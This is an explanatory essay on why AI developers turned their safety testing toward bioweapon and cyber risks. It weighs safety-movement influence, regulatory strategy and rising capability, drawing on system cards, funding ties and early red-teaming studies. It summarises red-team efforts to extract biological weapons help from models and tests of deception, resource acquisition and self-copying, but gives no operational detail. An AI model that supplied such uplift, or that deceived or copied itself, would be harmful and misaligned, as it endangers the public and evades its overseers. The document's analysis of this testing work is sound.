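# Why AI companies turned to bioweapon and cyber risks: safety-movement influence or regulatory strategy

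## The change to be explained and the three explanations

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for ways it could do harm and publish some of the results in a technical report or "system card". Around 2021 they tested mostly for offensive or biased text. By 2024 their safety work focused mainly on whether a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. We call this change the catastrophic-hazard turn.

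Lawmakers made the same shift. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety meant narrow use of data, independent audits and protection from discrimination. In SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, it meant preventing AI models from causing mass casualties or very large financial losses.

People disagree about why this happened. Some attribute it to founders, employees and donors who feared that AI could cause human extinction (the safety-influence account). Others think companies stressed catastrophes to shape the rules that would bind them (the regulatory-strategy account). A plainer explanation is that the models became more capable and tests showed it (the capability account).

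### What developers measured, 2021 to 2024

In December 2021 DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published *Scaling Language Models*, a report on its language model Gopher. Much of the safety testing concerned what the model would write about people. To measure toxicity, the researchers had the model continue each of about 10,000 sentence openings from the web 25 times, then scored the results with a classifier for rude or hostile comments. Larger models continued toxic openings with more toxic text, but the effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. The researchers also tested whether Gopher linked occupations with men or women, and whether it wrote more negatively about some races, religions and countries. Finally, they compared how well it predicted tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English. Larger models improved on both dialects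 at roughly the same rate, so the gap between them remained.

DeepMind already counted deliberate misuse among the risks of language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which its researchers published in the same month, lists 21 risks. It begins with discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, and covers malicious uses in its fourth part.

Two years later the same company tested its Gemini models for what *Gemini* (2023) calls dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable large-scale harm. Experts graded the models' answers to 50 hostile questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear hazards for accuracy and for how far a non-expert could act on an answer. The chemistry test used more than 360 closed questions. Other tests covered hacking puzzles, the ability to deceive people in conversation, and whether a model could acquire resources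 and improve itself without human help. The team concluded that the models were unlikely to give out CBRN information that would lead to catastrophe.

Gemini's developers still tested for bias and toxicity, but the models scored close to 99% on most of the standard bias datasets, and the team asked for new ways of measuring bias. This is relevant to why companies turned to other risks, because developers could no longer learn much from some of the old tests, whatever anyone's politics.

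OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) gives the clearest picture of the later practice. OpenAI scored the model in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Under its rules, a model that scores "high" in any category cannot be released until safeguards lower the score to "medium". The model attempted 172 hacking puzzles and solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. For biology, OpenAI measured uplift, which is how much better a person does at a dangerous task with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary tools alone. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a special version of GPT-4o that never refused. An internal advisory group rated the model low-risk in every category except persuasion,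 which it rated borderline medium. The card also reports tests of whether the model serves speakers with different accents equally well.

So the companies mostly added weapons and cyber tests to their existing tests for social harms, though the older kind of testing may have shrunk. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 release reports for how much detail developers gave on social harms. Detail on bias fell over time, and one developer told the researchers that bias is "not a priority right now", citing the political climate. Developers still reported most consistently on sensitive content, a category that includes hate speech. The study excluded biosecurity tests, so it cannot show that weapons testing caused the decline in reporting on bias.

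### The accounts as their defenders put them

Defenders of the safety-influence account trace the change to ideas that long predate ChatGPT. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or work, adopted this concern, and part of the movement now ranks existential risk above every other cause. A safety movement of researchers, founders, funders and online forums grew around these ideas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the whole research field as "heavily influenced" by effective altruism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found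 close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a small group with disproportionate influence on policy. VentureBeat reported that technology billionaires were funding work on AI security, especially where it touches biosecurity. On this view, the people who would write bioweapon tests already had funding and a theory of the risk before any model could pass such a test.

The argument is weakest in moving from influence over a research community, or over a debate in Washington, to influence over what a company tests before a launch. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a statement by the movement's main funder (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all ranked the danger of AI catastrophe alongside nuclear war as a global priority. But an executive might say so out of conviction or calculation, or because the company's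 own engineers had alarmed him.

According to the capability account, companies turned to these risks because their models improved, so neither the safety movement nor regulatory strategy is needed to explain the change. A model that is good at biology and programming is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. There was little to test for in 2021, when DeepMind published a conversation in which its model Gopher said that e^(iπ) + 1 equals 2, when it equals 0. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported a significant increase in cyber uplift over its earlier models, though not enough to reach the level it defines as critical.

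The timing of the test results is a problem for this account. The results from 2023 and 2024 were mostly reassuring, and companies had already built the tests by then. A defender can reasonably answer that it makes sense to test for a danger before it appears, and the Gemini team does describe its dangerous-capability tests as an early warning system. But someone still had to decide which dangers to test for, and they could not have based that decision on the 2023 scores.

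The regulatory-strategy account has two versions, which people often treat as one. One version holds that heavy rules keep out rivals, because an established company has the money, lawyers and testing staff to handle licences and audits and a newcomer does not. On this view, talk of catastrophe makes such rules look reasonable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this charge in 2023, and his firm, a16z, has since argued that advocacy groups use doomsday scenarios to help write laws while taking money from established corporations that gain when competition weakens. a16z invests in the newcomers, so it also has a stake. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites Andreessen among those whose complaints on this subject seem to serve their own interests.

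The other version is about liability. Victims of present harms, such as discrimination, defamation, copyright infringement and injury to vulnerable users, can sue, but nobody can sue over a pandemic that has not happened. Critics of AI companies therefore say the companies benefit when a legislature spends its hearings on engineered viruses. *Brainrot* (2026) describes interest groups, including the AI industry, as fighting over which AI risks to address first. Wang writes that terms like "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down a wider debate about safety. However, Wang's evidence is about how lawmakers define "safety", and there is little in it about what any company intended.

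These two versions conflict. A company that wants barriers needs a catastrophic-risk law to pass in a form that hurts other companies more, while a company that wants a diversion needs only the conversation about these risks and would prefer no law. If a developer warns of bioweapons and then fights a bill about them, that is evidence against the barriers version and fairly strong evidence for the diversion version. If both support and opposition count as proof of "regulatory strategy", companies' positions on bills cannot test that explanation.

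### Believers and profiteers together

The economist Bruce Yandle argued that regulation lasts especially well when one group supplies a sincere moral argument for it and another makes money from it. His example is the ban on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists wanted on moral grounds and bootleggers wanted because it gave them a day without legal competition.

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied this theory to the licensing agency that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the Senate in May 2023. Yandle writes that Altman's appeal may be altruistic ("who can know?"), but that a sheltered market would also let OpenAI help set everyone else's standards. This stretches the theory a little, because Altman plays both parts. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen described two separate groups, the devout opponents of alcohol and the gangsters who sold it during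 Prohibition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that such alliances need not be cynical, since people in an industry may share the advocates' worries. The cost of complying still falls hardest on small firms.

The combined account explains why critics can find both true believers and large profits in the same company. It is hard to refute for the same reason, since it is consistent with proof that an executive is sincere and with proof that he gains. It can be tested only where the believers and the companies want different things, as with a safeguard that reduces a company's sales without hurting its rivals. If the company adopts that safeguard anyway, the profit motive does not explain the decision.

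### Governments had reasons of their own

Security officials cared about weapons and China regardless of what the companies thought. Wang points to American export controls on advanced chips, which began mostly as competition with China and later took on the language of AI safety. Wang also points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose idea of safety included civil rights, jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors who train models. Traces of these government concerns appear in the developers' documents. OpenAI presents the GPT-4o system card as consistent with its voluntary commitments to the White House, and it wrote its biology questions with Gryphon Scientific, a contractor with experience of dangerous biological agents in national-security work. Google chose outside testers for Gemini partly for their expertise in areas listed in the White House commitments,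 the executive order and the Bletchley Declaration (the joint statement from a 2023 summit in Britain). Companies may therefore have turned to these risks partly because governments asked them to. It is unclear how much weight to give this explanation, because companies and safety advocates were advising the same governments about what to ask for.

### What counts as regulatory capture

Critics often call the regulatory-strategy account "regulatory capture". Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company asked for, good laws that companies lobbied for, and unsuccessful lobbying campaigns. Some industry influence is useful, because companies know things about their models that regulators do not.

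The classic model of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described established firms using regulation to keep newcomers out. Most people who accuse AI companies of capture have this model in mind. Later scholars widened it to cover industries that get rules too weak to protect anyone, or no rules at all. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this outcome for AI. Stigler's model fits the barriers version of the regulatory-strategy account, and the wider model fits the diversion version.

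A company can pursue a regulatory strategy for years without achieving regulatory capture, so the absence of a captured law does not show that the company had no such strategy. And since people disagree about what the public interest in AI is, two observers can agree on every fact about a company's lobbying and still disagree about whether capture took place.

### Three questions and five tests

Much of the disagreement over why AI companies turned to catastrophic risks comes from treating three questions as one: where the concern began, why companies adopted it, and why it lasted. A company's founder might worry about engineered pandemics before the company has a product. In 2023 its board might fund a biology testing team because the company has made a public pledge to the White House, and two years later the team might survive because a government customer wants its results. A writer who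 studied only the founder would have good evidence that the company acted from conviction, while one who studied only the customer would have good evidence that it acted for money.

Five tests help to tell the accounts apart. Timing is mostly evidence about where the concern began. Differences between companies, gaps between their public and private positions, and what they are willing to give up are mostly evidence about why they adopted it. What companies do when their incentives change is the best evidence about why the concern lasted.

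| Test | Safety influence | Strategy: barriers to rivals | Strategy: diversion from liability | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Work on catastrophic risk starts before models are dangerous and before lawmakers take an interest | Warnings grow when licensing is on the table and rivals are catching up | Warnings grow when lawsuits and bills on present harms arrive | Safeguards follow test results, hazard by hazard |
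| Differences between companies | Firms with the most founders, staff and money from the safety movement go first | Market leaders go first; challengers object | Firms most exposed to lawsuits go first | Firms with the strongest models go first, whatever their origins |
| Public and private positions | The same in both | Private lobbying for rules that rivals will find harder to meet | Public alarm, private lobbying against liability | Internal test results match the public warnings |
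| Cost to the company | Accepts delays, lost sales and binding rules | Accepts costs that weigh more on rivals | Prefers cheap pledges that nobody can enforce | Costs rise with measured danger |
| When incentives change | Safeguards stay as long as the people do | Interest fades when no licensing law is in prospect | Interest fades when the threat of lawsuits does | Safeguards stay as long as tests show danger |

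The safety-influence and capability accounts lead to the same prediction about public and private positions and nearly the same one about changed incentives, so those tests in the table mainly distinguish the two accounts from strategy. Differences between companies should help distinguish safety influence from capability, but only if close ties to the safety movement and strong models don't always occur together. If the firms with the closest ties also build the strongest models, both accounts would explain why those firms went first. The informative cases are a leading developer with few such ties and a less advanced one with many.

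The combined Bootleggers and Baptists account has no column because its predictions come from the other columns. It predicts the same behavior as the safety-influence column where acting on safety convictions costs a company little or earns it money, and the same behavior as one of the strategy columns everywhere else. Its hardest test is therefore what companies do when acting on those convictions would be expensive.

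### How much one piece of evidence is worth

A small calculation shows how to use the tests. Every number in it is made up. Suppose someone thinks that safety influence and regulatory strategy are equally likely to explain one company's conduct, which is to say the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if safety influence is right ÷ probability of the evidence if regulatory strategy is right)

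Now the company's chief executive warns Congress about AI-made pathogens. A sincere executive would do this with a probability of, say, 80%, and so would a strategic one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. The testimony gives the observer no evidence about which account is right, however dramatic or widely reported it is.

Then suppose the company holds back a profitable product for three months after one of its own tests goes badly, with no law requiring the delay and no announcement of it. Suppose also that the probability of this is 30% if safety influence is right and 10% if regulatory strategy is right. The delay is three times as likely under safety influence, so the odds move to 3 to 1 and the probability of safety influence rises from 50% to 75%. Of the two events, the delay is less likely under either explanation, but it is the one that changes the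 probabilities.

The calculation so far leaves out the capability account. An engineer-run company with no ties to the safety movement might also hold a product back after a bad test, again with a probability of 30%. If the three accounts start out equally likely, the odds after the delay are 3 to 1 to 3 for safety-movement influence, regulatory strategy and capability, in that order. The delay is therefore evidence against regulatory strategy, but it doesn't help decide between the other two.

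The calculation also depends on whether the pieces of evidence are separate. If the company later publishes a blog post about the delay and its chief executive describes it in an interview, the observer still has only one delay to count. Multiplying by 3 again for each retelling would raise the odds to 27 to 1 based on a single decision.

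## 2010 to 2021: how people and money concerned with extinction reached the AI companies

The safety-influence account holds only if people who feared human extinction were inside the AI companies, or close to them, and could affect what the companies did. Many people fit that description. Some founded the companies, some gave or invested money, and one of the main donors took a board seat. Most of them were in place years before any developer tested a model for help with weapons. This supports the account, because it shows that the concern did not begin as a reaction to lawsuits or bills, but there is still a gap of several years to explain.

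### The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky started, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and put an engineered pathogen a close second. The company's early investors included Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped start Skype. Tallinn later co-founded two organisations that work on extinction risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

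Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet that Coefficient Giving funds, describes the DeepMind of the early 2010s as a home for people interested in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. DeepMind gave them more resources, time and prestige than a university could, at a time when most academics thought the subject "very fringe".

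Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits "doomer" writing in passing with inspiring Altman to found the company, but Altman's own blog is better evidence. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

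OpenAI's charter, from April 2018, turned some of this concern into commitments. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or concentrate power unduly. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. It expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less research over time. OpenAI was worried about a race in which nobody had time to take precautions, and the charter names no weapon or pathogen.

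### Open Philanthropy's grant and Karnofsky's board seat

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor, reached OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

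Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

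Biology does not come up in this reasoning. Open Philanthropy listed "deliberate misuse" of AI as one of two kinds of risk, alongside unintended consequences, but named no particular misuse.

It is unclear what the board seat changed. OpenAI moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view on secrecy, but that shift came before Karnofsky joined, so he cannot have caused it. OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might have to stay secure to prevent accidents or misuse. In its 2017 explanation, Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had already moved toward its view and that it knew of no remaining clear disagreement. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which includes a line about publishing less, is also closer to the funder's view.

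OpenAI also made the first approach. It asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger grant. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, describes Altman as relaxed about the deal, more inviting the funder to join than selling it a seat. One commenter says Karnofsky kept pressing OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is "pretty tough" to establish what any director changed. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the rest of the record. The first question on Open Philanthropy's list for following up on the grant was whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to the funder's own thinking.

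Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, before the AI companies turned to catastrophic hazards. But VentureBeat reported that all the outside directors on the board that fired Altman in November 2023 had connections to effective altruism.

### Anthropic's founders and investors

Anthropic has the closest ties of the three. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its president, had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them.

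The Amodeis already knew the funder well. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei have since married.

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker. Moskovitz had now put money into two of the three companies, as the donor behind Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and as an investor in Anthropic.

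The next round, in April 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led it, and Anthropic said it would spend the money on infrastructure for studying the safety of large models. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn. VentureBeat puts FTX's stake at $500 million. If FTX bought all of that stake in this round, it supplied about 86% of the money.

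In 2021 Anthropic said it wanted to make large models more reliable, by making them easier to interpret and steer and by using more human feedback in training and deploying them. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) explained these aims in terms of bias, because models like GPT-3 absorb prejudices from the internet text they learn from. So although Anthropic had founders from the safety movement and money from the movement's richest backers, it did not at first publicly emphasize weapons.

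FTX is a special case because it went bankrupt in November 2022. By the time Anthropic was publishing policies on biological weapons, Bankman-Fried was in no position to ask the company for anything. His money bought computing power for people who already held their views, so it could help the company grow without changing its positions.

### Why biology came with them

The movement counted engineered pandemics among extinction risks from early on, and Legg and Altman both mentioned them alongside AI. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are one person's guesses, but the book became standard reading in the movement, and anyone who accepted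 the numbers would rank engineered pandemics below AI but far above nuclear war.

Open Philanthropy organised its giving in much the same way, with AI and biosecurity as two focus areas within its work on global catastrophic risks. Specialists call the biological half "global catastrophic biological risks", meaning outbreaks, natural or engineered, that could overwhelm the combined ability of governments and companies to control them. In 2017, the year of its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy also gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological attacks.

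Open Philanthropy lists 24 later biosecurity grants, with titles dated between 2023 and 2025, that total about $32 million, which is only part of the programme's spending. The largest individual grants went to organisations that work on policy: $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. SecureBio, a non-profit that has since written biology tests for AI models, received $8 million in three grants, mostly for general support and a project to detect new pathogens early. About $3.7 million paid for antiviral drug research at two companies and a university.

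None of the 24 titles mentions AI. The programme mostly paid for ordinary pandemic defence, which would have been an odd choice if its aim had been to give AI companies a frightening subject to talk about. Its effect on the companies was probably indirect. It paid people who knew about pathogens to work in the same small community as people who worried about AI, and the funder's staff knew both groups.

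Legg and Altman, however, named AI and engineered germs as two separate dangers. Neither was talking about a chatbot that helps someone make a germ, so somebody still had to connect the two. A person who ranks AI first and pandemics second is well placed to do so, but so is a biologist with no interest in effective altruism, or an official who works on weapons proliferation. Dario Amodei trained as a biophysicist and might have made the connection whoever his investors were.

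### What Ahmed and colleagues observed

The most detailed study of how these ideas spread is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that she and her Princeton colleagues started in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, supported. They noticed that people tended to come from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, philosophy and physics, and that many had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

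A notice for an early talk about the research at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, lists the four channels studied. The first is online community-building, which uses web forums and career advice to bring in students and steer them toward jobs. The second is forecasting, where people put dates and probabilities on future AI. The third is research, much of it posted on forums without peer review so that people can build on each other's work within days. The fourth is prize competitions, which pay people to work on the community's questions. In 2022, for example, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI risk.

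This is good evidence that a community exists and recruits, and that its members took jobs throughout the technology industry. It is weaker evidence about what companies decided, because none of the four channels includes a meeting where executives choose which tests to run before a launch. By design, the study covers one community in depth and leaves out parallel ones, such as researchers who work on bias, so it can't compare how far each group's ideas spread. Starting from the Future Fund's grants would also tend to turn up the best-funded and best-connected people.

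Ahmed both studies and criticizes the movement. On the podcast she called its fears speculative and described the public release of ChatGPT as a marketing stunt. She also said that tech companies were "potentially building teams around this". That is a guess, yet the safety-influence account depends on it more than on any other claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* raises a different concern from the same study, that a community so reliant on trust and reputation may come to think alike. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites Ahmed and colleagues but concludes that the community's effect remains to be seen. He points out that the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI development made headlines but did not slow it.

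### Decisions on record and guesses from personal ties

A few documented decisions show that people worried about extinction chose to become involved with the AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and took a board seat in order to influence its approach to safety. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders wrote a charter that assumes AGI is dangerous.

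Linking these ties to the companies' later tests for weapons risks requires an inference. Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. This shows that they talked, but hardly anything about what the companies later decided. The advice also went in both directions. When Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading organisations of their kind, it relied largely on its technical advisors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. When a funder and a company agree, an outsider therefore cannot tell who persuaded whom.

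Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre on biological threats at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, gave VentureBeat another reason for caution. He said that until recently effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with much experience in the field had probably met them. If he is right, ties to the movement would be common even among people it had not influenced, so one more tie is only weak evidence of influence. Nevo is hardly neutral, as Open Philanthropy helped to fund his centre, but his reasoning is sound. It applies equally to Open Philanthropy's later grants for policy staff in Washington and for studies of uplift.

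### GPT-2 and the problem of timing

OpenAI's conduct in 2019 is the best early test of the account, because that was the first time the company held back a language model over safety. In February it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs in a similar style. OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It said that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

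When OpenAI announced GPT-2, Karnofsky was on its board, Dario Amodei was a co-author of the paper, and its charter was less than a year old, but the company warned about disinformation. A year later, the GPT-3 paper, with Amodei as its final author, discussed misinformation, phishing, fraudulent essays, bias and energy use, but not pathogens. DeepMind's Legg had put engineered pathogens second on his list of risks in 2011, but ten years later the company was testing Gopher mostly for toxic and biased text.

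If the people were the same in 2019 and 2023 but the warnings were different, the people alone cannot explain the difference. A defender of the safety-influence account could make a good case that the concern already existed but the early models were too weak to worry about. GPT-2's writing became incoherent within a page and it would have been useless in a laboratory, so nobody had any reason to test its biology. On this view, the movement had already decided which risks to look for, and began looking once models were capable enough to pose them.

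Changes in the movement's own conversation give some support for this. *From Paperclips to Bombs* studied 884 posts about AI risk on LessWrong from the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the year after. It used software to sort the posts by how closely they resembled two sets of sample sentences, one about hypothetical disasters with superintelligent machines and one about present dangers, such as criminals using AI to write malware. Attention shifted toward the present dangers after ChatGPT came out, and a little further after GPT-4. Mostly the same people were writing about both kinds of risk. So even people who had worried about AI for years turned to misuse only after they had seen a capable product.

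But the method may exaggerate the shift. One of the sample sentences for present dangers mentions ChatGPT, which a post from 2021 could not match. The authors also checked the sorting by hand on only 40 posts.

Accepting the reply means giving up part of the account. If the movement's concern had no effect until models improved, then capability explains when the turn happened, and influence explains at most which dangers the companies chose. The reply also fits poorly with GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI warned about disinformation before anyone had shown that the model could cause much of it, so waiting for proof was not the company's usual practice. It may have picked disinformation because politicians and journalists had discussed it so much since the 2016 American election. In that case, public concern determined the company's choice of danger at least once, even though people from the movement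 were involved. An internal memo from 2019 or 2020 proposing biology tests for later models would greatly strengthen the reply, but no company is publicly known to have released one.

The movement's influence better explains which risks the companies chose, though it doesn't explain every choice. More capable models could have led companies to concentrate on fraud, surveillance or harm to lonely users, so capability alone doesn't explain why they put pandemics near the top. The movement's list of risks explains that choice. The movement is also the most likely source of the tests for whether a model could acquire resources and improve itself without human help, a question that few people outside it were asking in 2021.

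But the companies' list differed from the movement's. They adopted CBRN, which also covers chemical and radiological weapons, and Ord gives odds for neither. The grouping comes from military and civil-defence planners, who have used it for decades. Concern about cyberattacks was not distinctive to the movement either, since DeepMind's researchers had already included them in their 2021 list of risks, alongside discrimination and toxic speech. The movement's influence seems clearest in the companies' attention to biological risks and self-improving machines, while their other concerns look more like those of a security agency.

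## 2022 to January 2024: the first tests for weapons help

In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. More than 50 people took part, from fields that included chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, as well as fairness, disinformation, law and healthcare. OpenAI described their findings in the GPT-4 System Card, which it published with the model in March 2023.

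Some of the testers put the same weapons questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and the model could explain obscure public information in terms a non-expert could follow. It also gave vague or wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone would not be enough to make a weapon, but that it could change what a would-be weapon-maker could find out. The company did not publish how many questions or testers the comparison covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether saving several hours was typical or rare.

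In another experiment, a tester connected GPT-4 to software for searching chemical literature and suppliers, and used it to look for compounds similar to a known cancer drug. Anyone able to assemble that software probably knows enough chemistry to manage without the model, so the experiment was better evidence of what GPT-4 could do than of who would benefit from it.

The dates fit poorly with the regulatory-strategy account. OpenAI gives a date only for the start of recruitment, August 2022, so the weapons specialists may have joined later, but they had finished by March 2023, before Altman proposed his licensing agency to the Senate that May. OpenAI could still have planned its lobbying a year ahead, but the system card contains no evidence that it did, and the weapons tests were part of a long list that also covered bias and privacy.

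The safety movement's influence is easiest to see in a separate test of whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and Open Philanthropy advisor. The center found that GPT-4 could not do either effectively. The weapons testers are harder to link to the movement, because their profession is older than it. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

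### Anthropic's 150 hours

Anthropic's biology work began a few months later, probably around January 2023. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published on 26 July, covers the previous six months. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's staff and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of its model. They used a private version without the monitoring that protects the public one.

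Anthropic found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were infrequent in most of the areas it studied but not in all, and larger models did better. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor "relative to solely having internet access" and let them do things they otherwise could not. It called both effects "likely small today" but expected them to become a real risk within two to three years.

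The comparison with the internet was a judgement by people who had seen the results. In the same post, Anthropic listed measuring the speed-up against a search engine as one of the important experiments it still wanted to run. It withheld the details as too sensitive, a reasonable precaution with this subject, but readers therefore had to trust the company on the point in dispute.

Five days before the post, Anthropic and other companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House to test for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and Dario Amodei had just raised the subject in the Senate. Those events may well explain why Anthropic published in July, but not why it hired biologists in January.

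One passage in the post offers weak support for the regulatory-strategy account. Anthropic wrote that governments are "naturally familiar" with national security, which makes it a good area for them to work on with AI companies. Anthropic was therefore thinking about its audience when it described the work, but a company sincerely worried about pathogens would also want to talk to security officials. In a later post, Anthropic's red team said the company started with biology because of the severity of the possible consequences. The team acknowledged that a sceptic might question this choice, since Anthropic's models are generalists and many other security threats could have come first.

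By July 2023 Anthropic had also added filters to its public model and changed its training to reduce harmful answers about biology. It did this while describing the danger as small, which the simplest version of the capability account would not predict. But few paying customers want help with a pathogen, so the filters probably cost the company little and are weak evidence of how much it would have given up for safety.

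### A classroom and a hackathon

While the companies kept most of their results private, academics published two small studies that policy writers later cited. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an hour-long class in an MIT course, held after GPT-4's release that March. "Dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm.

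Students with no scientific training, along with some instructors, formed three groups of three or four people and asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses and directed the groups to published material about obtaining them. The researchers who reported the exercise, several of whom worked at MIT or SecureBio, concluded that once scientists credibly identified pandemic agents, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. They recommended that outside specialists evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it.

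A one-hour classroom exercise cannot support a conclusion that strong. No group used only a search engine, so there was nothing to compare the chatbots with. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, and an ordinary member of the public might not have known what to ask. The paper's methods section acknowledges these limits, calling the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous experiment. The paper also states that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic.

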